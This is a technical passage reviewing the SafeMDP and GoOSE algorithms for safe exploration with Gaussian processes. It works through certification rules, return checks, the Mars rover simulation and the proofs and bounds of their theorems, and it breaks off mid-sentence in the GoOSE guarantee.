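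In round 3 of the example, the path from C to B is C, D, A, B, and D has a certificate but is not yet in Ŝ_3. The path in the lemma therefore lies in S_t but not always in Ŝ_t. In their text, Turchetta and colleagues have the agent search for the shortest path within Ŝ_t, but their pseudocode and the lemma use S_t.

Searching for a route only within Ŝ_t can leave the agent without a way home. Suppose the way back from C ran through D and then another state D′, both with certificates by round 3. The agent could drive to C in that round and take a reading. By round 4 the safe-and-returnable set would include D but not D′, so a search confined to Ŝ_4 would find no way out of C, while a search in S_4 would find one. The sensible reading is that the agent chooses its targets from Ŝ_t and may drive across anything in S_t.

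The proof also needs certificates to be permanent, since it uses paths from earlier rounds. In the experiments a state could lose its certificate, because they did not intersect each new confidence interval with the earlier ones. Suppose the agent enters C, takes a lower reading there than expected, and the new data pull D's lower bound below h. The agent then has no certified way out of C, and it learns this only after entering. With the intersection, D would keep its certificate and the agent would return across it. Relying on the old certificate is justified if β_t is large enough for all the intervals to hold at once, but less so with a fixed multiplier of two.

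The return check also ignores the length of the return path and how narrowly its squares meet the safety threshold. A route over 50 squares whose lower bounds all sit exactly at the threshold passes, just as a single step to a clearly safe square does. If those bounds are two standard deviations below the mean and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 squares is unsafe is about 68 per cent. A designer who fixes β could reasonably require a wider margin on return paths than on the target.

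### Slopes that are safe in one direction

A rover's safety on a slope depends on which way it is going, so SafeMDP gives each action its own extra state. This action-state, written s_a for action a in state s, has only one action, which leads to f(s, a). The algorithm runs unchanged on the enlarged map.

Suppose square C is one metre from its neighbour B and 60 centimetres lower. With the Mars threshold of about −0.47 metres, moving down from B to C is safe because its safety value is +0.6 metres, but moving back up is unsafe because its value is −0.6 metres. If the height difference were 40 centimetres, both directions would be safe.

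On Mars, the known rule f links every square to its neighbours in both directions, so a one-way drop like the one in the six-state example appears only when the agent can certify the action-state for going down but not the one for coming up.

The rover cannot turn back in an action-state, because the only exit leads to the landing square. The move from B to C therefore passes the return check only if there is a way home from C. Otherwise the action-state never enters Ŝ_t and the rover stays at the top, however gentle the descent. Taken literally, the one-step reach rule also needs two rounds to add each new square, one for the action-state and one for the square it leads to.

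The code published with SafeMDP works with moves in a similar way. In the Python package `safemdp`, *reachable_set* takes a graph in which every link has an action and a yes-or-no safety mark, and returns the states the agent can reach from the starting ones. *compute_true_S_hat* applies both checks and returns a table with one row per state and one more column than there are actions, presumably for the state itself. For a map of 120 by 70 one-metre squares with four actions, the table has 42,000 entries. The function also accepts a copy of the graph with every link reversed, which lets it check for a way back by searching from home, because a state has a way home exactly when home can reach that state along the reversed links.

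Turchetta and colleagues tested what happens without these checks on a map of that size, with a hill too steep to climb in one corner and a crater in another. When they kept the safety threshold but dropped the return check, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target and explored very little. When they dropped only the threshold, the return check excluded nothing, because every square has a way back on a planet assumed to be flat. The rover drove across the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. With both checks, SafeMDP explored the ground around the crater and stayed out of it. It also left out some safe moves near the edge, because the GP would have needed more data to certify them.

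The GoOSE experiments do not test the return check any further. In their artificial maps, Turchetta and colleagues gave each move the same safety value in both directions, and on Mars they used the absolute steepness, which has the same effect. Every safe step could be undone by an equally safe step back, so the return check had nothing to reject.

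## Choosing the next measurement: the SafeMDP loop

The agent may visit any state in the safe-and-returnable set Ŝ_t, but measuring most of them would be of little use. For example, another reading from the middle of a plain already certified as safe gives a rover little information about the ground beyond. SafeMDP therefore considers only states where a reading could enlarge the certified set, and the agent measures the one whose safety value is most uncertain.

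### Expanders

For each state s in Ŝ_t, SafeMDP counts the uncertified states that a good reading at s could certify:

g_t(s) = number of states s′ outside S_t with u_t(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

If this number is at least one, s is an expander. The test is the Lipschitz rule for certification with the upper bound u_t(s) in place of the lower bound l_t(s). The agent has to assume the lowest plausible value when deciding where it may go, but it can assume the highest when deciding where to measure, because s is already safe and a low reading would only waste the trip.

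SafeMDP uses the count only to separate expanders from other states, so a state where a reading could certify fifty squares as safe ranks no higher than one where it could certify only one. The count also includes states that the agent could never enter or could never leave. The rover may therefore take readings near a crater's rim that only help certify squares inside the crater, where it would be trapped.

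Among the expanders, the agent chooses the state with the largest width w_t(s). Turchetta and colleagues reason that a noisy reading is most informative where the uncertainty is greatest. For a GP, a reading at s provides ½ log₂(1 + σ_{t−1}²(s)/σ²) bits of information about q, where σ_{t−1}(s) is the GP's standard deviation at s and σ is the measurement error. In the row of cells used earlier, after one reading of 1.5 in cell 0, a second reading there would provide 0.5 bits, and a first reading in cell 1 would provide 2.3.

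The agent needs new certified states, and information about q is only a proxy for them. The agent measures an expander with a wide range before one with a narrower range, even when the first has a low mean and will probably certify nothing, while the second has a high mean and would probably certify several states.

### One full round

Round t of SafeMDP goes as follows:

1. The agent computes l_t(s) and u_t(s) for every state from all its readings so far.
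2. It certifies every state that the lower bounds in Ŝ_{t−1} vouch for, which gives S_t.
3. It keeps the certified states that are at most one step from Ŝ_{t−1} and have a certified way back, which gives Ŝ_t.
4. It finds the expanders in Ŝ_t.
5. If there are none, or if every expander has a width of at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it picks the widest.
6. It travels there by the shortest path through certified states.
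7. It takes one reading and adds it to the GP's data.

The published pseudocode puts the stopping test last, after the agent has travelled to its target and taken a measurement. This order fails when there are no expanders, because the agent then has no target.

For step 6, SafeMDP uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from the current state, always extending the shortest route found so far, until it reaches the target. Every move counts the same, so the agent takes the route with the fewest moves, even if it passes through squares that barely meet the threshold. Dijkstra's algorithm also allows each move to have its own weight, so a designer could steer the agent away from those squares by giving moves into them a higher weight, with almost no extra computation.

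To see how one round leads to the next, suppose the row of cells begins at cell 0, the seed contains only that cell, and the agent can move one cell left or right. As before, h = 0, L = 0.5, and the range extends two standard deviations on either side of the mean. The agent intersects each new range with the earlier ones.

| Round | Certified set S_t | Ŝ_t | Expanders, with width | Target | Reading |
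|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (2.00) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0 (0.40), 1 (1.65) | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 (1.36) | 2 | |

In round 1, the agent has no readings, so the GP's range is −2 to 2 everywhere, except that the seed raises the lower end to 0 in cell 0. A lower bound of 0 does not certify any other cell as safe, but a value of 2, the top of the range, would certify every cell within 4 metres. Cell 0 is therefore an expander, and the agent measures where it stands.

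In round 2, the nearest uncertified cell is cell 3. A measurement at cell 0 could still certify it, since 1.68 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.18, and so could one at cell 1. The agent moves to cell 1 because its range is much wider. In round 3, the nearest uncertified cell is cell 4. Cells 0 and 1 are too far away to certify it, even at the top of their ranges, so cell 2 is the only remaining candidate.

Once a state stops being an expander, as cells 0 and 1 have, it can never become one again, because upper bounds can only fall and the certified set can only grow. This keeps the agent from repeatedly measuring the interior of its safe region.

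### When the agent stops

When the loop ends, the agent knows the safety value of every remaining expander to within ε, but it may know the values of other states much less precisely. In the row of cells, the width in cell 1 is 0.39 at the start of round 3. Later readings in nearby cells narrow it a little, but the agent does not measure cell 1 again, even if ε is 0.1.

The accuracy ε affects whether the agent can expand the safe region. Suppose the agent has reached cell 5, where the true value is 0.52, and needs a lower bound of 0.5 there to certify cell 6. With a measurement error of 0.1, n readings in cell 5 narrow its range to a width of about 0.4/√n, so after 16 readings the range is roughly 0.47 to 0.57. If ε is 0.1, the agent stops measuring at this point, with cell 6 uncertified. With a much smaller ε, it would continue and certify cell 6 after about 100 readings.

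If the true value in cell 5 were 0.45, no number of readings would certify cell 6 as safe under the Lipschitz rule. After about 16 readings, cell 5's upper bound would drop below 0.5, and the cell would no longer be an expander.

Halving ε therefore requires about four times as many readings at each uncertain expander, but the agent leaves out fewer safe states. When an expander's confidence interval is at most ε wide, its lower bound is within ε of the true value, so the agent has certified every state that the expander's true value would certify with a margin of ε.

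### The price in travel

SafeMDP chooses each target without regard to distance. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes the most of each reading but can lead to long paths between readings. One reviewer of their paper warned that the robot might oscillate between two distant extremes.

In a corridor, this can make the agent travel much farther than necessary. Suppose the agent starts in the middle, has to clear 20 cells on each side, and extends the measured stretch by one cell with each reading. By symmetry, the GP is equally uncertain about the next cell at either end of an unbroken measured stretch, so the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the nearer end. The agent makes 60 moves if it finishes one side before starting the other, and 820 if it alternates. Both routes take 40 readings, so they are equally good by the measure SafeMDP tries to keep low.

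On the 120 by 70 metre map of the Mars simulation, opposite corners are 188 moves apart. The rover covers about 20 metres in 16.6 minutes, so driving between them would take about 2.6 hours even without detours. If all 525 iterations involved such a drive, they would take 57 days in total. The real total was certainly lower, but the selection rule does not limit driving time.

If each reading means drilling a sample, a long drive to the most informative spot may be worthwhile. If the sensor works instantly, the agent could also take readings along the way without travelling farther, but SafeMDP takes one only at the target. Each extra reading would, however, add to the GP's computation.

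*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Biyik, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm designed to reduce the number of actions. It also relies on Lipschitz continuity, but its agent does not know in advance where its actions lead. In SafeMDP's setting, a simple fix would be to divide each expander's width by the length of the trip to it, or to pick the nearest expander whose width exceeds ε. Either change would probably shorten the total distance travelled but require some extra measurements.

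### The Mars simulation

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height data for Martian terrain at latitude −30.6° and longitude 202.2°. The data came from HiRISE, the high-resolution camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Map | 120 by 70 metres, in 8,400 one-metre squares |
| Moves | Up, down, left, right |
| Steepest climb the rover can manage | 30°, or 58 cm per step |
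| Threshold h | −tan 25°, a climb of at most 47 cm per step |
| Kernel for the heights | Matérn with ν = 5/2, length scale 14.5 m |
| Prior standard deviation of the heights | 10 m |
| Measurement error | 7.5 cm |
| β | Fixed at 2 |
| Accuracy ε | 15 cm |
| Length of run | 525 iterations, or until the first unsafe move |

The one-metre squares improved on the 20-metre squares used by Moldovan and Abbeel, who had to thin out and smooth the height data. A 20-metre square can hide a ditch that would stop a rover. Turchetta and colleagues could use the full resolution because a GP treats small irregularities as measurement noise.

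With ν = 5/2, the modelled terrain is smooth enough for its slope to change gradually, so readings on one stretch of ground help predict the slope of the next. The gap between 25° and 30° adds a margin of 11 centimetres per step, so a rover that slightly exceeded the threshold would not necessarily have failed.

If β = 2 means two standard deviations, an ε of 15 centimetres requires the standard deviation of the height difference across a step to fall to 3.75 centimetres. This is half the error of a single height reading, so the rover must combine several readings to reach it.

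The rover started at the top centre of the map, on fairly level ground. To its right lay the hill it could not climb and, further down, the crater it could enter but not leave. Turchetta and colleagues ran SafeMDP alongside four alternatives:

| Method | How it chose its moves | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Most uncertain expander | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area |
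| No expanders | Most uncertain move among all the safe ones | Stayed safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return check | Kept the threshold but ignored the way back | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Most uncertain move on the whole map | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random | Random moves | Explored for a while, then attempted an unsafe move |

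SafeMDP took at most 525 readings on 8,400 squares and covered most of the ground that the rover could safely use. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a GP can use measurements to predict the safety of unmeasured terrain.

The version without a threshold failed both because it lacked a safety check and because it could choose distant moves. A GP is most uncertain far from any reading, so an agent that can pick any move on the map tends to pick a distant one and drive across unmeasured ground to get there. An agent limited to certified moves cannot do this, because its certificates extend only a short way beyond its readings.

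Random exploration is the standard way for reinforcement learning agents to discover new actions, but here it ended in failure. The rover explored some ground first, so it failed later than a rover that drives straight to unexplored terrain, but nothing in the method would have prevented the failure.

The comparison with the version that ignores expanders is the most informative about the loop itself, because both methods were safe and differed only in where they measured. That version corresponds to an earlier method by Schreiter and colleagues for safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses a GP to search for a system's best setting. It takes some readings at squares that cannot help certify new ones. Squares along the border of the map, for example, have readings on one side only, so the GP is relatively uncertain about them, but there is nothing beyond the border to certify. The same goes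 for squares at the foot of a hill that is clearly too steep.

Turchetta and colleagues compared the two after equal numbers of iterations, and therefore of readings, but did not compare the distances driven. Their result shows that expanders save readings, but not how much driving they save, because the version without expanders may have driven more or less per reading than SafeMDP.

Because L served only to identify expanders in this experiment, a wrong value could not make the rover unsafe. If L were too high, the agent would overlook useful expanders and might stop early. If it were too low, the agent would waste readings on states that could not help expand the safe set. L matters much more in the theory, where too low a value can lead the algorithm to certify a dangerous state as safe.

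### How far the result carries

These results come from one site and one starting point. One run without an unsafe move is weak evidence of how often SafeMDP is safe, because a method that failed in half its runs would have an even chance of producing the same result. This is a particular concern with a fixed β, for which no guarantee covers the whole run.

The evidence is weaker still because the one-metre grid required tuning. The next square is always a metre away, and under more cautious settings the GP would be too uncertain about it to certify the move. Cautious settings would work on a finer grid, where the next square would be closer. If Turchetta and colleagues tuned on the terrain they tested on, which seems likely, then safety there was partly a result of the tuning. One reviewer asked how anyone could obtain the length scale and noise level when the heights are unknown, and how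 sensitive safety was to getting them wrong. The reported results cover only one set of values, so they do not answer either question.

Two reviewers also objected that the paper did not compare SafeMDP with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, even though the experiment borrowed their setting. One of them thought the tests only showed the importance of the method's parts. That is a little harsh, because the version without expanders stands in for an existing method, but the tests did leave out the main competitor. The comparison looks feasible, since Moldovan and Abbeel had already run their method on a grid more than half the size of the SafeMDP map. Because their method has no hard safety threshold, the two methods might well have explored different parts of the same crater rim.

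The missing comparison also leaves the claim about speed untested. The reviewed draft claimed a "vastly reduced computational cost", and a reviewer complained that the experiments never examined it. The published paper says only "reduced" and still gives no running times. The path search should take less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's linear program, but SafeMDP also has to update a GP in every round, which takes longer as the readings accumulate.

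The code for SafeMDP is public, so it can be tested on other terrain. Felix Berkenkamp's *SafeMDP* repository, under the account befelix, contains the Mars experiment and a smaller example that draws a random world from a GP and explores it. Such worlds would be a good way to measure how often a fixed β fails, but the results would be optimistic because the GP's assumptions hold in them by construction.

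## What is proved about safety and completeness

The case for SafeMDP consists of the Mars experiment and a theorem with two parts, one on safety and one on coverage. Turchetta and colleagues described the theorem as, to their knowledge, the first full exploration result for an MDP with a safety constraint.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that q has norm at most B and Lipschitz constant L, that the seed is safe and connected, and that β_t follows the formula in the SafeMDP paper. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent passes through during the run satisfies q(s) ≥ h, however long the run lasts.

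For the second part, let t* be the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β_{t*} · γ_{t*}) ≥ C · |R̄_0(S_0)| / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

Then at some round t_0, no later than t*, the safe-and-returnable set lies between two fixed sets:

R̄_ε(S_0) ⊆ Ŝ_{t_0} ⊆ R̄_0(S_0)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and the vertical bars count the states in a set. The left-hand set contains every state an agent could add to its map if it knew the safety values only to within ε. The right-hand set contains every state it could add with perfect measurements. SafeMDP therefore finds every state in the left-hand set and no state outside the right-hand set.

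The probability is over the measurement noise, since q is fixed. Both parts hold whenever all the confidence intervals contain the true values, so the chance that either fails is at most δ, not 2δ.

### The two reference sets

Both sets come from the reach and return operators, together with one for certification. Given a set S of states that the agent can use, the safe operator adds every state that the true values in S would certify with a margin of ε:

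R_ε^safe(S) = S ∪ {s : q(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S}

One round of ideal exploration keeps the states that also pass the other two checks:

R_ε(S) = R_ε^safe(S) ∩ R^reach(S) ∩ R̄^ret(R_ε^safe(S), S)

Repeating this step from the seed until nothing changes gives the lower reference set, R̄_ε(S_0). Setting ε = 0 gives the upper reference set, R̄_0(S_0). Neither set depends on any readings, so both are fixed before the agent starts, but computing them requires knowing q.

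Take the row of cells one metre apart, with h = 0, L = 0.5, cell 0 as the seed and an agent that can move one cell left or right. Suppose the true safety values are as follows:

| Cell | True value q | Farthest cell it certifies with ε = 0 | Farthest cell it certifies with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 5 | 4 |
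| 5 | 0.45 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 6 | 6 |

The upper reference set is cells 0 to 5, because cell 4 can certify cell 5 but cell 5 cannot certify cell 6. With ε = 0.2, the lower set is cells 0 to 4. The theorem does not determine whether cell 5 is certified, because the lower bound in cell 4 could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 when the agent stops, and certifying cell 5 requires 0.5.

### How the proof works

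With β_t chosen as the theorem requires, every interval C_t(s) contains the true value q(s), for all states and all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the proof uses no probability.

Safety takes one line. If the agent has certified s, some state z in Ŝ_{t−1} vouches for it, and therefore

h ≤ l_t(z) − L · d(s, z) ≤ q(z) − L · d(s, z) ≤ q(s)

The second inequality holds because the interval at z is valid, and the third because q is Lipschitz. Turchetta and colleagues write this as an induction over rounds, starting from the seed. But the inequality depends only on the current bounds, so certification errors do not build up from round to round. Since the agent always has a route through certified states, every state on that route is safe too.

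The coverage proof considers a period in which Ŝ_t does not grow. If the prior variance is at most 1, the squared width of a measured state is at most C · β_t times the information gained from that measurement, in nats. The total information gained from all measurements is at most γ_t, so the squared widths sum to at most C · β_t · γ_t.

While Ŝ_t does not change, no new expanders appear and no confidence interval gets wider. After T measurements in this period, the widest interval among the expanders is therefore no wider than the interval of any measured state when it was measured, and its squared width is at most C · β · γ / T. Once T reaches C · β · γ / ε², every expander's interval has width at most ε.

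At that point Ŝ_t must grow if it is still missing any state in the lower reference set. In the row of cells, suppose Ŝ_t is stuck at cells 0 to 3. The true value in cell 3 is 0.8 and its upper bound is at least 0.8, so cell 3 is an expander until cell 4 is certified. When the width in cell 3 falls to 0.2, its lower bound is at least 0.6, which certifies cell 4. The same argument applies to every state on the route back, so the missing state also passes the return check and enters the set, which contradicts the assumption that the set was stuck.

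The safe set also cannot grow forever. Lower bounds never exceed true values, so the agent cannot certify any state that perfect measurements would not, and Ŝ_t stays inside the upper reference set R̄_0(S_0). Each growth step adds at least one state, so there are at most |R̄_0(S_0)| steps. Each step needs at most T readings, and t* is the product of these two bounds.

The proofs in the 2016 paper by Turchetta and colleagues mostly use SafeOpt's techniques. The arguments that the confidence intervals are valid and that their widths shrink come directly from the SafeOpt analysis. To handle the reach and return constraints, the paper adds a lemma that a safe route always exists and a proof that the way back is certified along with the target.

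### The bound in numbers

Suppose the measurement error is 0.1, the upper reference set has 1,000 states, ε is 0.5, and the information capacity is 10 nats. Suppose also that the intervals extend 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. In the theorem β is the square of this multiplier, so β = 6.25. Then C is 1.73, and one growth step takes at most

T = 1.73 × 6.25 × 10 / 0.25 ≈ 433 readings

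For 1,000 growth steps the bound is about 430,000 readings, roughly 800 times the 525 iterations of the Mars test. The Mars map had different settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the bound clearly does not predict how long a real run takes.

With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ still held at 10, the SafeMDP paper's formula for β_t gives a far larger bound of about 7 trillion readings, which would take around 230,000 years at one reading per second.

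Even the smaller figure is far too high for this example. With a multiplier of 2.5, a single reading narrows a state's interval to just under 0.5. The agent never measures a state it already knows to within ε, so it would measure each state at most once and take at most 1,000 readings.

The excess arises because the proof starts a new information budget of γ after every growth step, although γ limits what the agent can learn in the entire run. In the GoOSE paper, Turchetta and colleagues note that the earlier analysis ignores readings taken before the set stopped growing. They count readings state by state instead, so their result holds for any order of measurement, but they give each state the full budget and arrive at the same bound.

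Applying the information limit once to the whole run gives a much smaller bound. The agent takes every reading at an expander whose confidence interval is wider than ε, so t readings contribute more than t · ε² to the sum of squared widths. That sum is at most C · β · γ, so t is less than C · β · γ / ε², or about 433 readings in total. This removes the factor of 1,000, provided the agent keeps updating its sets when it has nothing left to measure.

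Holding γ at 10 understates the larger bound, because γ_t grows with the number of readings. The agent would gain 8.8 nats from 430,000 readings of a single state. If the 1,000 states were unrelated, γ would be about 5,300 nats. A γ of 10 after that many readings corresponds to a map on which q hardly varies, so any real terrain would have a larger γ and a larger bound.

On a finite map, t* always exists because γ_t grows no faster than the logarithm of t, so t eventually exceeds β_t · γ_t. The bound depends only weakly on δ. In this example, lowering δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the multiplier from the GoOSE paper from 2.5 to about 2.7, which raises the bound by 16 per cent.

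### What "complete" leaves out

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will eventually cover all the safe states, though one of the 2016 reviewers expected it to do so slowly. In the row of cells, cell 6 is safe, with a value of 0.4, but the agent will never enter it however many readings it takes. Even if cell 7 and everything beyond it were perfectly safe, the agent would not reach them. On a real map, those cells could be a large plateau on the far side of a narrow strip of marginal ground. The only remedy within the method is a second seed on the plateau.

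What counts as complete exploration therefore depends on L. With L = 1, the upper reference set shrinks to cells 0 to 3. With L = 2, it contains only cell 0, so an agent that never leaves its starting cell counts as having explored completely. The theorem still holds when L is set too high, but it then guarantees almost no exploration.

A finer grid generally lets the agent pass through more places, but it also has more states. If the cells were half a metre apart, a value of 0.25 would be enough to certify the next one, and the agent could pass cell 6 as long as q stayed above 0.25 along the way.

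The upper reference set is the most that an algorithm extrapolating only with L could classify as safe without visiting unsafe states. Turchetta and colleagues describe it as the limit for any algorithm, but the kernel contains more information than L. With exact readings in cells 0 to 5 and a length scale of 2 metres, the GP predicts 0.39 for cell 6 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Two standard deviations below the mean is 0.14, so the direct rule would certify a cell that the Lipschitz rule never can.

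The return check also excludes some states. Both reference sets omit a crater floor with no way out, however safe it is to drive on. They also omit a safe loop, like the one through C and D in the six-state example, if the agent cannot certify its far side from the near side. No cautious agent could do better on this loop, because it would have to enter C before knowing whether it could leave.

### Measurements are not moves

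The theorem bounds the number of readings but not the driving time, because the agent may have to cross the whole explored region between consecutive readings.

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address this for their algorithm SNO-MDP, which first explores for safety and then collects reward in the region it has certified. Their agent updates its model along the way to each target, and their t counts actions. The condition on t* becomes

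t* / (β_{t*} · γ_{t*}) ≥ C · |R̄_0(S_0)| · D / ε²

where D is the diameter of the MDP, the number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. If the 1,000 states in the example form an open 40 by 25 grid, D is 63 and the bound is about 27 million moves. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, D is 999 and the bound is more than 400 million. Combining D with the smaller count of 433 readings gives about 27,000 moves on the open grid.

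The one-sentence proof presents the result as an extension of SafeMDP's theorem from samples to actions. However, D is the diameter of the whole map, and the proof does not account for the agent being restricted to the certified part. If the safe ground forms a horseshoe around a crater, its two ends could be ten steps apart across the crater but several hundred apart along the safe ground. The factor should be the longest trip inside the certified region, which can be much larger than D.

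The printed definition of D also has a slip. It uses one policy to minimise the longest trip over all pairs of states, whereas the usual diameter allows a different policy for each pair. Under the printed definition, a single fixed policy would have to lead from every state to every other, which on the open grid means touring all 1,000 squares. Wachi and Sui presumably intended the usual definition.

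### What survives the practical shortcuts

The published experiments fix β and certify states directly from the GP's intervals, without intersecting them or using L. The two shortcuts damage different parts of the theorem:

| Part of the theorem | With a fixed β | With direct GP intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All intervals contain the true values with probability 1 − δ | Lost | Kept if β_t is valid |
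| If they do, no visited state is unsafe | Kept | Kept, and L is no longer needed |
| The agent stops after finitely many readings | Kept | Kept |
| The agent finds the whole lower reference set | Kept if the intervals are valid | Lost |
| The agent stays inside the upper reference set | Kept if the intervals are valid | Lost, but harmlessly |

Fiedler and colleagues list the SafeMDP paper among those whose fixed β invalidates the theoretical safety guarantees. A run is still safe if every confidence interval happens to be valid, but the probability of that is unknown.

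Wachi and Sui also fix β at 2 in their experiments. In their theory, they multiply the standard deviation by the square root of the correct factor, so the intervals are too narrow whenever that factor exceeds 1.

The direct rule loses completeness because the next cell keeps some uncertainty that measuring nearby cells cannot remove, not because of β. Under the Lipschitz rule, precise knowledge of one cell is enough to certify the next, which forces the set to grow. Suppose the seed contains only cell 0, whose true value is 0.9. With L = 0.5, the Lipschitz rule easily certifies cell 1. Even with a perfect reading in cell 0, the GP predicts 0.79 for cell 1 with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the lower bound at two standard deviations is −0.15. Under the direct rule, the agent measures cell 0 until its estimate is accurate enough, then stops without exploring any other cell.

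The stopping guarantee still holds under both shortcuts because it depends only on the GP's variances. The variances fall in the same way whether or not the GP models q correctly, so stopping on schedule does not show that the agent's intervals were valid.

Even without the shortcuts, the theorem would have added little to the Mars result, because it describes the agent's map at some point before t*, not how much the agent has covered by a given round.

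The full theorem can be recovered by replacing the fixed β with the computable multiplier of Fiedler and colleagues. They did this for SafeOpt, in a variant called Real-β-SafeOpt that keeps the original guarantees. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* reports that this variant performed well in numerical tests and stayed safe. The same replacement should work in SafeMDP, because its proof uses β_t only to make the intervals valid and to limit their widths. The agent would also have to intersect its intervals and certify with the Lipschitz rule, and B and L would still have to be correct. In the 1,000-state example the multiplier would be at most about 6.1, which raises the smaller count from 433 readings to about 2,600.

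## Exploring only what a goal requires: GoOSE

SafeMDP learns the whole region it can safely reach, whatever the agent's goal. That suits an agent surveying the ground, but a rover driving to one rock needs only one safe path. In the corridor described earlier, the agent is in the middle with 20 cells on each side. If its goal is the cell at the right-hand end, SafeMDP takes 40 readings and makes up to 820 moves, while an agent that ignored the left side would take 20 readings and make 20 moves.

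Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) to avoid this waste. For many tasks, good algorithms that ignore safety already exist, such as path planners and methods that search for the state with the highest reward. GoOSE is an add-on to such an algorithm, which they call the oracle. The oracle chooses the destination, and GoOSE measures the safety value q only to find out whether the agent can safely go there.

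### The oracle and the optimistic set

The oracle may choose only from the optimistic set, which contains the states that could still turn out to be safe, reachable and returnable. GoOSE builds this set in the same way as the safe-and-returnable set Ŝ_t, by certifying states and checking paths repeatedly until nothing changes. The difference is in the rule for certification. A state s passes the optimistic version if some state s′ already in the set satisfies

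u_t(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

The optimistic set uses the upper bound in place of the lower bound, and ε allows for the agent never learning a safety value exactly. Before the agent takes any readings, the upper bounds are high everywhere, so the optimistic set usually covers the whole map. Low readings then remove parts of it.

The loop works as follows:

1. The oracle proposes a state from the optimistic set.
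2. If the state is in Ŝ_t, the agent goes there and collects whatever the oracle wanted, such as a measurement of the reward r.
3. If it is not, the agent takes a reading of q at a state in Ŝ_t that GoOSE selects.
4. GoOSE updates the GP and both sets.
5. If the proposed state has dropped out of the optimistic set, the oracle proposes another. Otherwise the loop returns to step 2.

GoOSE therefore eventually either certifies a proposed cell as safe or rules it out. Suppose the oracle proposes cell 7 in the row from the previous section. Cell 5 has a true safety value of 0.45, but it would need 0.5 to certify cell 6. With ε = 0.1, GoOSE rules out cell 6 once the upper bound on cell 5's value falls below 0.6, which takes about two readings in cell 5. This also rules out cell 7, which can be reached only through cell 6.

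The printed loop has a small flaw at step 5. The margin ε applies to the optimistic set but not to certification, so a state can be certified and drop out of the optimistic set in the same round. For example, if the range in cell 4 is 0.505 to 0.595 and ε is 0.1, the lower bound certifies cell 5, but the upper bound minus ε is too low to keep it in the optimistic set. The pseudocode then discards cell 5 as a destination. This cannot make the agent unsafe, and checking first whether the state is certified would fix it.

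### Choosing what to measure

When a proposal is still undecided, GoOSE gives each uncertified state in the optimistic set a numerical priority, which is higher the more the state matters for the proposal. It starts with the highest-priority states and looks for states in Ŝ_t that could certify one of them. A state s qualifies if its width is more than ε and its upper bound u_t(s) is high enough that u_t(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ at that priority level. If no state qualifies, GoOSE moves down to the next level. Otherwise, the agent measures the qualifying state with the largest width.

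This example uses the same row of cells, with L = 0.5, two standard deviations, cell 0 as the seed and cell 4 as the goal. The goal has the highest priority.

| Round | Ŝ_t | States that could certify cell 4, with width | Measured | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (2.00) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 (1.65), 2 (2.69) | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 (0.76), 2 (0.40), 3 (1.62) | 3 | 0.8 |
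| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | |

The agent certifies the goal after three readings. SafeMDP would need four, because cell 2 enters its set a round later and SafeMDP measures cell 1 in the meantime. The difference is small in a row this short, and it comes from GoOSE's repeated expansion, not from directing measurements toward the goal. If the row also extended to the left, SafeMDP would take readings there too, while GoOSE would take none, since no cell on that side could certify cell 4.

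Turchetta and colleagues recommend basing the priority on shortest paths. Each move has a positive weight, and a state's priority is minus the total weight of the lowest-weight path from it to the goal inside the optimistic set. The designer then only has to choose the weights. One option is to give a move a low weight if the two states are close under the kernel, because the agent can then easily certify each state on the path from the one before. Another is to give it a low weight if a reading at the state would reveal a lot about the goal.

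With this priority, GoOSE plans the best route as though all undecided ground were safe, then checks the part of the route just beyond the ground it has certified. If the readings show that a hill blocks the way, GoOSE removes the hill's squares from the optimistic set, finds the best route around them, and updates its priorities to match.

In the map experiments, the priority also accounts for the path from the start. It is minus the sum of two terms, the cost of reaching the state from the start through certified ground and κ times the cost of continuing to the goal through the optimistic set, where κ > 1. This gives getting closer to the goal more weight than the length of the whole route, so the agent tends to find a path early, though not necessarily the shortest one. The printed formula applies the minus sign only to the first cost, so an implementation that copied it would rank the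 states farthest from the goal highest.

If every state has the same priority, there is only one level, which contains every undecided state. The candidates are then all the expanders with a width above ε, and the agent measures the widest, as in SafeMDP. This makes the two methods nearly equivalent. Turchetta and colleagues describe them as fully equivalent, but GoOSE still ignores expanders that could only certify states outside the optimistic set, such as the floor of a crater that readings have shown to have no way out. The near-equivalence also requires the oracle to keep proposing uncertified states, because GoOSE stops exploring as soon as it has certified the current proposal.

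### The guarantee

GoOSE's theorem makes nearly the same assumptions as SafeMDP's and gives the same worst-case number of readings, t*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and at some point no later than t*

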